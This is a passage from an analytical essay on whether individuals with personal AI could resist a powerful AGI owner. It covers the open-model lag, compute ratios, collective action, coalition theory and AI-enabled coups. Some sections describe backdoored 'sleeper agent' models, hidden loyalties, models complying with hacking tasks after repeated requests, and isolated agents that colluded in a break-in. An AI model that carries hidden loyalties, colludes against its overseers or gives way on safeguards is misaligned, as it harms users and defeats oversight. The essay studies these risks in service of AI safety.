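A household that could get, pay for and run an AI as good as anyone else's would be like a client whose lawyer is as good as the opponent's. The second half of premise 5 is that individuals could not have comparable power of this kind. Critics of the premise answer that an AGI's owner is dangerous only while other people have nothing similar, so if everyone has capable AI, nobody is far ahead.

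### How the case for wide access developed

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with this aim. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the OpenAI founders' belief that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills", spread as widely as safety allows. The journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI's co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whether they might empower a villain such as Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would probably stop an occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it. Musk said that if everyone had AI powers, no person or small group could have an "AI superpower".

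The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied within a week in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagined rich people in the 1920s who fear that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can make from car parts, though a small mistake destroys half the world, and they post the instructions to every household. Alexander thought that OpenAI's plan made sense only if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. If AI went from a cow's intelligence to far beyond a human's within a month, there would be no time for everyone to get their own. Publishing the designs would also let the world's most careless builder determine how fast AI was developed.

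He doubted that a private monopoly was much of a threat anyway, because software costs almost nothing to copy and a government would probably act once somebody became a quarter as powerful as itself. This may be right, but the government would then be protecting the household, which doesn't support the idea that the household could protect itself.

OpenAI's leaders privately accepted part of his objection. In a January 2016 email quoted in Willison (2024), co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that if AI improved suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open code would help somebody unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AGI, and that sharing the benefits would be enough. Musk replied "Yup", but in 2024 he sued the company, partly for giving up on openness. Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI had been "on the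 wrong side of history" about open models. That August it released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. Two days later it released GPT-5, a closed model that scored about nine points higher on the index described below.

Nick Bostrom, who introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, examined Musk's argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He agreed that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise AI's benefits. But once everyone has the same code, the remaining differences come from computing power and data, so he expected influence to follow existing wealth and power more closely. That would reassure someone who feared a lucky start-up, but not a household with little wealth or power.

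Meta later became the best-known defender of open models. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, argued that people would soon get most of their information through AI assistants, and that they needed a variety of assistants for the same reason they need a variety of newspapers. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* in July 2024. A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, he promised everyone a superintelligence of their own but wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. LeCun has since left Meta. Both men still support open models, but the research organisation Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark of April 2026 as available only through an interface, without its parameters.

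### How far behind the public is

Anyone with a subscription can use many of the best closed AI models, but subscribers depend on the companies that run them, which can withdraw access. An individual who wants an AI that no company can withdraw needs an open-weight model, and these are usually some months behind the best closed ones.

Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares them on hacking, using 70 separate tasks and several simulated networks. One network requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has more recent comparisons.

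| What the test measures | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| General ability, since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Separate hacking tasks (AISI) | 4 to 5 months |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking ability, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |

AISI found that open models lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months on hacking, for models released between January and September 2025, so open models had gained ground by the middle of 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that the Chinese open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made closed models so profitable.

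However, these figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's general index, the real lag would be closer to eight months than four.

A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares each open model with the first closed model that scored as well. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

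All these figures describe systems that fall short of AGI. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a trial of six models, including the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's index, on work done by its staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The lags therefore show how quickly others have copied today's AI, and developers of an AGI might guard it more closely.

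### What runs at home

The best open-weight models are too large for an ordinary computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run smaller models that matched the best AI of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers often tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

A forecast by Ahmad Osman, who promotes home computing, suggests that the delay could be much longer. In a talk that AI Engineer (2026) summarises, he predicts that one such card will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and calls this conservative. On AISI's separate hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026. If Osman is right, a home user would get that level of ability nearly two years after the closed laboratories' customers did.

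People can run better models by renting a larger machine. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the closed models it matched. A household could afford $46 for an important task, but the company that owned the machine could refuse to rent it to them.

### Functions that the maker keeps back

Two people can use the same model and have very different capabilities available to them. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it limited the model's strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, September 2026). Such limits are reasonable because an AI that can find flaws in its user's router can also find them in other people's. A household may even benefit from the limits if the people with full access work for the companies that make its software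 and fix the flaws they find.

The limits are a problem if the household's opponent is the AI's owner. The owner writes the rules for customers and could exempt itself. It can also use a new model for months before selling it, and comparisons of released models would not show that lead.

Open-weight models either have no such limits or have ones that users can get past. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task but complied after a few repeated attempts. When commercial filters hampered its investigation, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A household therefore has to choose between the best model, which lacks some functions, and an older open-weight model that has them all.

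### Whose side a personal AI is on

An AI system that secretly served someone else's interests could leave its user worse off than having no AI at all. A company that rents out an AI can retrain it, read what users tell it, or switch it off. The company could also profit from its customers' trust without doing anything that looked like an attack. Suppose an assistant steered each user towards an insurance policy that cost $50 a year more than the best one available, and the company received the difference. With 100 million users, the company would collect $5 billion a year, and few users would notice.

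AISI points out that people can run open-weight models without sending data to the maker, and that the maker can't later change or withdraw them. The maker therefore loses most of its control after release, but whatever it trained into the model remains. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told that it was 2024. The usual safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Somebody who downloads a model can inspect its billions of weights, but nobody can yet reliably detect a hidden loyalty by doing so.

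For this reason, knowing how a company trained its model may help a household more than having a copy of it. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) treats openness as a separate choice for each part of AI development. Bostrom also thinks openness about safety methods and an AI's goals is probably good, even where openness about code is not.

An AI might also side with other AIs instead of its user or maker. Bostrom observes that competition among humans did little to help the other human species that once lived alongside them. He compares people among powerful AIs to the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which sought safety by joining whichever strong state seemed likely to win. Even if the AIs restrained one another for a while, he sees no good reason to be confident that this would last.

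Some evidence suggests that AI agents will cooperate in ways nobody authorised. METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. But they came from one company and had similar tasks. Agents working for different people, with instructions to protect those people from one another, might find much less to agree on.

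AIs could also fail their users at the same time without having agreed to. Bostrom warns that open development encourages laboratories to build on the same code, so many AIs may share a fault. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about institutions that rely on shared models. Suppose ten neighbours each have an AI with a 10% chance of missing a new kind of fraud. If the AIs fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If they are copies of one model and always fail together, the chance is one in ten. The neighbours would be safer with a mixture of models, even if some were a little worse than the best.

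### One kilowatt against a data centre

Suppose none of these problems arises, and a household and an AGI's owner run the same model, with the same permissions and complete loyalty. The household runs it on a home computer that draws one kilowatt. The owner runs it on SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) puts the data centre's power at about 946 megawatts, which is 946,000 times what the home computer draws.

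If their hardware is equally efficient, the owner can run 946,000 copies for every one that the household runs. Together, those copies could do as much thinking in a second as the home computer does in eleven days, and as much in a day as it does in about 2,600 years. The real ratio is probably larger, because a data centre's chips do more work per unit of electricity than a home computer's, though some of the data centre's power goes to cooling.

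How much this matters depends on how quickly extra thinking stops being useful. A ratio of 946,000 is nearly 20 doublings. If each doubling added 50 points on the Elo scale used in chess, the household would be almost 1,000 points behind and would score about one point in 300 games. If each doubling added only 10, it would be about 200 points behind and would score about one point in four games.

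Some self-defence tasks need very little thinking. One copy of an AI system is enough to read a contract, check each message for signs of fraud and remind its owner to ring the bank. Such help is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on standard tests falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a check that costs $100 today would cost between $1 and $4 in two years.

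Lower prices also help the AGI's owner. The owner could also download the household's open-weight model and test fraudulent messages on it in private. If one message in 100,000 would get past that model, an owner who tested a million would expect to find about ten that worked. The household could make this harder by giving its AI private instructions or using a second model from a different developer.

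An owner who attacked many people at once would have to divide this advantage. If the owner attacked 946,000 households, the data centre could run only one copy against each household's own. If 100 million households had such computers, their AIs would outnumber the owner's by more than 100 to one. Widely held AI would therefore make robbing everybody separately much harder than robbing one chosen household. It would help less against a method that the owner could find once and reuse everywhere, such as exploiting a flaw in a model that all the households ran.

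The ratio also changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If that growth continued, a household that kept the same computer for four years would fall behind by a further factor of about 450. The next section covers whether people could close the gap by pooling their machines.

### When a few months decide the outcome

If the amount of useful work the best AI can do doubles every year, someone whose AI is four months behind has about 79% of the leader's ability, which is close enough for most disputes. If the doubling time were a month, they would have a sixteenth of the leader's ability. If it were a week, they would have less than a hundred-thousandth. A four-month lag could therefore matter little or make self-defense hopeless, depending on how much AI speeds up its own improvement.

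Alexander later helped to write *AI 2027*, the scenario that Buterin criticised. In it, AI takes about a year, not a month, to go from outperforming the best programmers to superintelligence. A person whose model was four months behind would miss perhaps a third of that progress, and someone whose model was eight months behind would miss most of it.

The makers of open-weight models might also speed up if their own AIs helped with the research. The lag might then shrink from months to weeks as progress accelerated, and people's own AIs would keep roughly the same share of the leading AI's ability. But some of these developers keep up partly through *distillation*, training a model on a better model's answers. They couldn't do this with an AGI whose owner kept it entirely to itself.

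Bostrom also describes how openness could produce the monopoly it is supposed to prevent. A large group is much more likely to win if each laboratory has to make every discovery itself, but if everybody shares their discoveries, a small group might be the first to add the one missing idea. If enough computing power is already available, that small group could then pull far ahead very quickly.

The effect of a lag also depends on whether the people harmed during it can recover. If the owner of a more capable AI secretly empties a household's savings, the household may get an equally capable AI four months later, trace the theft and take the evidence to court. Catching up does not help someone who has died in the meantime, and it may come too late if the owner has used those months to take control of the courts or chip factories.

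The lag does, however, help the household against criminals. AISI describes it as preparation time. The companies that defend banks and software can use the strongest closed models for several months before anyone can download something similar without safeguards. A shorter lag might help a household protect itself, but it would also give its bank less time to prepare.

### Whether wide access arms attackers

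Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that one motivated person with AI might do what used to take a team of experts and a lot of money. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that if several people have an AGI that obeys them, any of them could try to subjugate the rest. If one adult in a million wanted to use AI to hurt strangers, that would be nearly 6,000 people worldwide. A developer who learned that such people were using its open-weight model could not take it back.

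Attackers can exploit software fixes that are published before users receive them. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The victim had to click only once. A careful household with the same model could have learned about the danger, but would still have had to wait for the update or stop using the browser.

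Altman replied to Levy that the good majority will contain the bad few. That works when other people can repel an attack or repair the damage, but not when a single success does lasting harm and attacking is easier than defending. Bostrom gives the example of a microorganism that is cheap to engineer but prohibitively expensive to protect against. He argues that if more people could make it, somebody would be more likely to release it, whether by accident, as blackmail or from a wish to destroy.

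Defenders of openness reply that attackers will get capable AI anyway. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that foreign governments are good at espionage and could steal closed models, so secrecy would mainly disadvantage everyone else. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, considers this overstated. He told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't change its defences that fast. Most households would be slower than the hospital, unless their devices updated themselves.

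Advocates of openness also rely on the cost of computing. Bill Hibbard, who imagined people buying artificial brains of different sizes, supports open-source AI and replied to Alexander's essay in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). His argument depends on how much computing the first human-level AI would need. If only a large organisation could assemble that much, a reckless stranger could download the plans but not use them. Hibbard was more worried about large projects working in secret, and wanted public opinion to turn against them.

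Zuckerberg made a similar argument about misuse, writing that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check bad actors who have less. This is quite a good answer to the worry about criminals. A thief with a gaming card would face a bank with a data centre, and the bank's defences would also protect the households that use it. But the argument depends on the defenders having more computing power. If the attacker owned the largest data centre in the world, a household would need help from others whose combined computing power matched it.

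## Joint defence, and what people can withhold from an owner

Premise 6 is that individuals cannot pool enough to defend themselves. This could be true because they have too little between them to stop an AGI's owner, or because they have enough but fail to combine it.

Households could together have enough computing power. If 100 million of them owned the one-kilowatt home computer in the earlier example, fewer than 1% of those households could together match the Colossus 2 data centre. Home internet connections are too slow to turn these machines into one giant computer, but each machine could run its own copy of a model and exchange short messages with the rest. In spring 2020, volunteers lent enough home computers to Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, to make its network faster than any supercomputer in the world.

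Matching the data centre would become much harder if people waited. If it grew 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates the world's capacity for running AI agents did, people would need about 92 million of the same home computers to match it after three years.

### Why people may not pay for a common defence

Lending a spare computer costs little, but a serious defence would cost more, and each household would be tempted to leave the cost to others. Suppose 100 households can pay into a shared defence against fraud, and each payment of $100 saves every household $3. If they all pay, each saves $300 and ends up $200 better off. A household that refuses while the other 99 pay saves $297 and spends nothing, so it ends up $97 better off than if it had paid. Refusing gives it the same $97 advantage however many others pay. If every household reasons this way, nobody pays, and each misses out on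 the $200 gain.

This is a *collective action problem*, in which everyone ends up worse off when each person does what is best for themselves. Hendrycks gives the example of fishers, who each do best by catching as much as they can, although none wants the fish to disappear. A fine of more than $97 for refusing to pay would make paying the better choice, which is one reason people fund police and armies through taxes. Without a government, people can shame or shun those who refuse, but this works better in a village than in a city.

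Some defences fail unless enough people join. Suppose an owner is about to take $1,000 from each of 100 households, and a joint lawsuit costing each participant $100 would stop it if at least 90 take part. A household that expects exactly 89 others to join should join, because paying $100 would save it $1,000, but if it expects only 50 others, it would be wasting its money. The lawsuit can therefore fail even if every household wants it to succeed, because they doubt that enough others will join. Hendrycks describes a seminar that collapses in the same way, because each absence gives the remaining members less reason to come.

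The owner could also defeat the lawsuit by promising to spare 11 households that stay out of it. Those 11 would keep their $1,000 and save the $100 fee. The other 89 would be one household short and would lose $89,000 between them. A persuasive AGI could identify the 11 households most likely to accept and approach them privately. They would have reason to refuse if they expected the owner to target them later.

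### Coalitions in a world without law

*Pillage and property* (Jordan, 2006) introduced *pillage games* as a model of Hobbes's world without government. The fear of being robbed next is central to these games. Gans left coalitions out of his model of an AI that robs people, but Jordan lets anybody join forces with anybody else. A more powerful coalition can rob any less powerful one without losing anything or risking failure.

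A coalition's power depends on who belongs to it and what they own. If *x* is the present division of wealth, π(*C*, *x*) is the power of coalition *C*. Power never falls when a coalition gains a member, and it rises when all the members get richer. A new division *y* can replace *x* if

π(*W*, *x*) > π(*L*, *x*),

where *W* is everybody who would gain from the change and *L* is everybody who would lose. People whose wealth would stay the same take no part. Jordan represents a balance of power by a *stable set* of divisions. No division in the set can replace another one in it, but every division outside the set can give way to one inside.

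In one version of the game, a coalition's power is its total wealth. Suppose Ann owns half of everything, and Ben and Cal own a quarter each. Ann is stronger than Ben, so she could rob him if Cal stood aside. But she would then own three-quarters and could rob Cal too. If Cal foresees this, he sides with Ben. Together they are as strong as Ann, so she can't rob either of them, even though each is half as strong as she is. If Ann had started with 51%, she could have taken everything, whatever Ben and Cal did.

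The threshold is one half only if everybody else unites. If the defenders owned only a tenth of the remaining wealth, an owner with slightly over 9% of the total would be stronger than them. The collective action problem therefore matters as much as how much people own. Jordan's game leaves this problem out because, in it, coalitions form whenever their members would benefit, and nobody can be protected without taking part.

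A balance of power may also protect the strong at the expense of the weak. Suppose Ann owns 50%, Ben 30% and Cal 20%. Ben can rob Cal, and Ann has no reason to stop him, because Ben would then own 50% and be no stronger than she is. A household could be in Cal's position if two companies with AGIs were strong enough to check each other.

In a version where numbers count for more than wealth, the larger coalition always wins, and wealth only breaks ties. This protects whoever is in the majority, but a household can't be sure of belonging to it. If three people own a third each, any two of them can rob the other and own half each. The victim might offer one of the robbers 60% to change sides. The robber should refuse, because the two people left with less could then combine and take that 60%. *Stable sets in majority pillage games* (2015) shows that three players have only one stable set, which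 consists of the three ways for two of them to split everything. With four players, or any larger even number, no stable set treats everyone alike.

*Pillage games with multiple stable sets* (Mackenzie, Kerber and Rowat, 2015) adds one player who is much stronger than the rest, with a strength of 10 before counting wealth. Three weaker players might have a strength of 2 each. Even if they own all the wealth, which counts for 1, their total is only 7 and they lose everything, except at four exact divisions of the wealth among them. One of these might give two of them 45% each and the third 10%. At these divisions, each has a strength of 3 when they act together, so their total is 10 and the strong player can't rob them. Moving even 1% of the wealth from one to another would bring their total back down to 7.

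Mackenzie and colleagues designed this example to prove that a pillage game can have more than one stable set, so its numbers have no meaning outside the game. But it does illustrate a real danger for alliances, which may be strong enough only while their members accept how things are shared. *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009) similarly finds that the balance of power is usually too delicate to support every efficient division of wealth.

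### How the many have checked the strong

People have often solved these problems well enough to restrain someone stronger than any one of them. Boehm (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, argues that many small societies are equal because their members deliberately keep them that way. Followers dominate their leaders and disapprove of anyone who gives orders too freely. They may mock, ignore or abandon a would-be ruler or, in extreme cases, kill him. Hendrycks contrasts this with capuchin monkeys, among which the strongest male eats first and mates with whichever females he chooses.

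These would-be rulers were easy to restrain because they had no guards and had to share food with the people they wanted to rule and sleep near them. Nomadic foragers could store little food, so nobody could build up a surplus to reward followers. Most settled farming societies were much more despotic, which suggests that accumulating resources weakened this check on rulers long before AI.

Unarmed crowds have also defeated governments that had armies. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan think the main reason is that far more people are able and willing to join a peaceful campaign. Soldiers may refuse to shoot at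 a large crowd because it is more likely to include their relatives and neighbours.

President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines and the Shah of Iran both fell because people they depended on stopped obeying them. In 1986, part of the Philippine army turned against Marcos, and other units would not attack the crowds protecting the rebels. In 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut off much of the Shah's income.

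The comparison may overstate how well nonviolence works, because people may choose peaceful methods when a government already looks weak. Governments also seem to have learned how to respond to it. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, compared with about 8% of violent ones.

Wars provide a harder test, because the strong side is trying to win by force. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied conflicts since 1800 in which one side had roughly ten times the material power of the other. The weak side won about 29% of them overall and 55% of those between 1950 and 1998. It won about 63% of the time when it used a different kind of strategy from its opponent, such as guerrilla warfare against an army trained for open battle, compared with 24% when both sides fought in the same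 way.

When guerrillas defeat a much stronger army, they usually do it by prolonging the war until the strong side's public or leaders tire of the deaths and expense, rather than by destroying the army. This happened to the United States in Vietnam. The weak side can wait longer because it usually has more to lose. This advantage depends on the strong side caring about its losses and having more important things to do.

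### Whether an owner would still need people

In most of these cases, people won by withholding something that the strong side needed. AI could make each of these things less necessary:

| What people can withhold | Why it has worked | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Factories, power stations and oilfields stop | AI systems and robots that run them |
| Taxes on their wages | The government runs short of money | Taxes on AI companies |
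| Obedience as soldiers or officials | Nobody carries out the orders | Armed robots and automated offices |
| Support for a long war | Voters object to the deaths | Machines that do the fighting |
| Custom | Companies lose sales | Sales to other companies and to governments |

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare this change to what happens in some oil-rich countries. A government funded by oil has less reason to educate its people and keep them healthy, because it doesn't need to tax their work. Drago and Laine expect AGI to have the same effect on governments and companies everywhere. Suppose a government raises $600 billion a year by taxing wages. A month-long general strike would cost it about $50 billion. If automation reduced that revenue to $30 billion a year and AI companies made up the difference, the same strike would cost $2.5 billion.

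Drago and Laine expect companies to replace people from the bottom up. In their example, an AI system does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Most companies would start by hiring fewer juniors, because dismissing people is unpopular and new systems make mistakes. As the systems improved, companies would lay off juniors, then managers, and eventually perhaps the chief executive. Any company that kept its staff could lose business to its rivals. Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions and sceptical investors could slow this down, and they reject the view that the replacement of workers is inevitable.

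The comparison with oil has limits. The Iranian government relied largely on oil revenue in 1978, but it still needed people to pump the oil. Retired people have little work to withhold, yet many countries spend a large share of their budgets on pensions and health care for them, because they vote and younger people expect to be old one day. People can therefore lose their economic importance without losing everything, at least while elections still decide who governs.

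In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) doubts that elections would survive for long. He argues that owners of capital have always needed skilled people and workers, and that AGI and robots would end this dependence. The rich would then have no reason to support a universal basic income and would gain by reversing reforms such as public education. He points out that governments built welfare states partly to prevent revolution, a threat that would be much weaker if machines did the policing. Carvalho presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

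He also mentions the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, who were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. Rifles made ordinary people more useful to rulers, because an army needed as many of them as it could get, whereas robot soldiers would make them less useful. Carvalho adds that people may stop learning difficult skills if they expect AI to outdo them, so they could lose their remaining bargaining power even sooner.

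People could lose their influence without anyone planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they can't run without human beings. As AI took over more of the work, each could gradually stop serving those interests. Losses in one area would speed up losses in another. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could spend their profits on lobbying for laws that workers would oppose. The paper's argument doesn't assume that any AI wants power. Joint defence would be harder against such a gradual change, because people might never agree on when the attack began.

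In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a more sudden danger, that AI could replace the people whose help is needed to seize power. Anyone seizing power has always needed many helpers, any of whom could refuse or warn others. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about one in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90%.

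Davidson and colleagues identify three ways AI could help someone stage a coup. The leader of a country or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into systems that an army or government later adopted. A small group could keep exclusive access to the AI best at hacking, strategy or designing weapons. They recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, having outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems.

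If this training worked, an AI could refuse orders as the soldiers did in the Philippines. But an owner with full control of the system might retrain it not to refuse, which would be much quicker than changing the minds of 1,000 officers. The protection therefore depends on other people being able to check what the owner has done.

### Using leverage before it goes

People still have most of their leverage, because companies need staff, governments need taxpayers, and AI laboratories need customers. If 50 million subscribers paying $20 a month cancelled together, a laboratory would lose $1 billion a month. The natural reply to Drago and Laine is that people should use this leverage now to obtain laws that will protect them later. Norway is an encouraging case because it was already a working democracy when it found oil, and the state saves much of the oil money in a fund for the whole country.

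*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. One reason is that nobody yet knows who will be ahead. Suppose ten companies each have a 10% chance of ending up with everything. A binding agreement to share equally would give each of them the same amount on average, without the 90% risk of getting nothing. All ten might sign it today, but once one company was clearly going to win, it would gain nothing by signing.

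The paper also recommends spreading data centres and chip factories across several democratic countries. If five countries each had a fifth of the world's AI chips, a country that attacked the others would face up to four times its own computing power. Chip factories take years to build and are hard to hide, so governments could probably detect a country that tried to break the agreement. A household would gain from this only if its own government restrained the people who ran the data centres.

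Carvalho emphasizes competition policy most, meaning laws that stop one company from buying or shutting out its rivals. Several owners with AGIs of similar strength could report one another's crimes and offer people better terms. But they could also agree to leave one another alone and share what they took from everyone else, as two players do in the majority game.

Hendrycks suggests that AIs could form coalitions against any AI that tried to seize control. He proposes that many AIs with different goals cooperate with people. He wants developers to prepare the technical means for this early, because adding security to the internet after it was built has taken decades. He accepts that such a group might collude against the people it was supposed to protect.

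*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes writing checks of this kind into law. It treats the most influential AI systems as a fourth force in society, alongside people, the state and companies, and would have each of the four able to check the others. The proposal relies on courts and elections that already work, so it would do little for people whose institutions had stopped responding to them.

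### States that deter one another

A government can't protect households if another country's AGI overpowers it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the view that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI could disable its rivals' defences cheaply and at little risk. On this view, AI would speed up AI research so much that even a small lead would keep growing. The leading country would then design weapons that no other country could counter.

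In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can prevent this by threatening to sabotage any rival that comes close. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction. A state could start by spying on a rival's project and disrupting it through hacking. If that failed, it could attack the data centres or their power supply. The threat works only if the state notices the danger in time and can set the project back further than the rival can tolerate.

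In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) are not convinced that such a commanding lead is possible, partly because the leading country would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. But they worry that a frightened country might attack anyway to stop a rival from getting ahead. They suggest that the United States could reduce this danger by committing not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so.

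They identify two problems with such promises. A penalty that matters today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer, and leaders may change, or change their minds, once they have overwhelming power. An owner's promise to share wealth with the public would raise the same doubts. A $10 billion penalty would take a tenth of a $100 billion fortune, but only a thousandth if AGI raised that fortune to $10 trillion. A penalty set as a share of the owner's wealth would grow with the fortune, provided that somebody could still collect it.

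Deterrence between states does little to protect a person from their own government or a company at home. Two countries could restrain each other for decades while each did as it liked with its citizens. Deterrence could even make things worse, if fear of a rival gave a government a reason to put all its AI under one command. Drago and Laine want to protect the world against disasters such as engineered diseases and large cyberattacks, so that governments have less reason to centralise AI for security.

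### Williams's platform

Williams thinks that people could outmatch an AGI if they reasoned together well enough. He proposes a platform called General Collective Intelligence (GCI), which would combine individuals into a single problem-solver that might be far more capable than any of them. He argues that groups now decide badly because emotions spread through a crowd more easily than careful reasoning, so decisions tend to favour whoever already has an audience, such as a leader or a large company.

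GCI is supposed to compare many lines of reasoning and choose those best for everyone, without a central authority. It might also give each person an AGI, linked to everyone else's by relationships that unsafe use would break. Anyone planning to misuse an AGI would then have to deceive more than 7.5 billion partners. Williams compares this to a body, in which each cell's ties to other cells limit the harm it can do.

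Williams cites Anita Woolley and colleagues, who reported in 2010 that groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others. But they studied small groups, so their results don't show that billions of people could reason as one. The comparison with a body is also less reassuring than it sounds, because cancer cells escape the limits that other cells put on them.

Williams acknowledges that nobody has implemented GCI. He has modelled how it might work in farming and health care, but only through conceptual case studies. He expects the platform to grow by organising itself, which makes it hard to say how anyone would test it on a small scale. People would also have to solve a collective action problem to build it, because the first users would have to contribute before the network was large enough to protect them. Ordinary institutions such as unions, courts and parliaments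 combine people's efforts less completely, but they already exist.

### Laws and voluntary promises in 2026

By October 2026, governments had obtained some commitments from AI developers, but many were voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. Nobody can enforce it in court, and a company that ignored it would not be breaking a law, though it might get bad press or lose the president's favour.

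Developers have withdrawn voluntary promises before. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It no longer intends to pause unless it has a significant lead over its competitors. This is the collective action problem again, because a laboratory that pauses alone bears all the losses from pausing and may only let a less careful rival get ahead.

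A law that applies to every developer can solve that problem. Illinois requires audits by law, so a company can't drop its auditor when a rival catches up. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets binding rules for developers of the most advanced models. But one state can't bind a developer that has no business there, and legislators can change their minds. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, until December 2027 and August 2028.

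Governments have so far agreed even less with one another. In September 2026, the United States and China set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and planned further talks, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either may build.

An audit may reveal that a company has trained an AGI to obey one person, which would help the public object in time, but it would not make the company depend on the public. To create that dependence, laws would have to give people something an owner could not do without, such as control over part of the company's computing power or a share of the company large enough to block its decisions.
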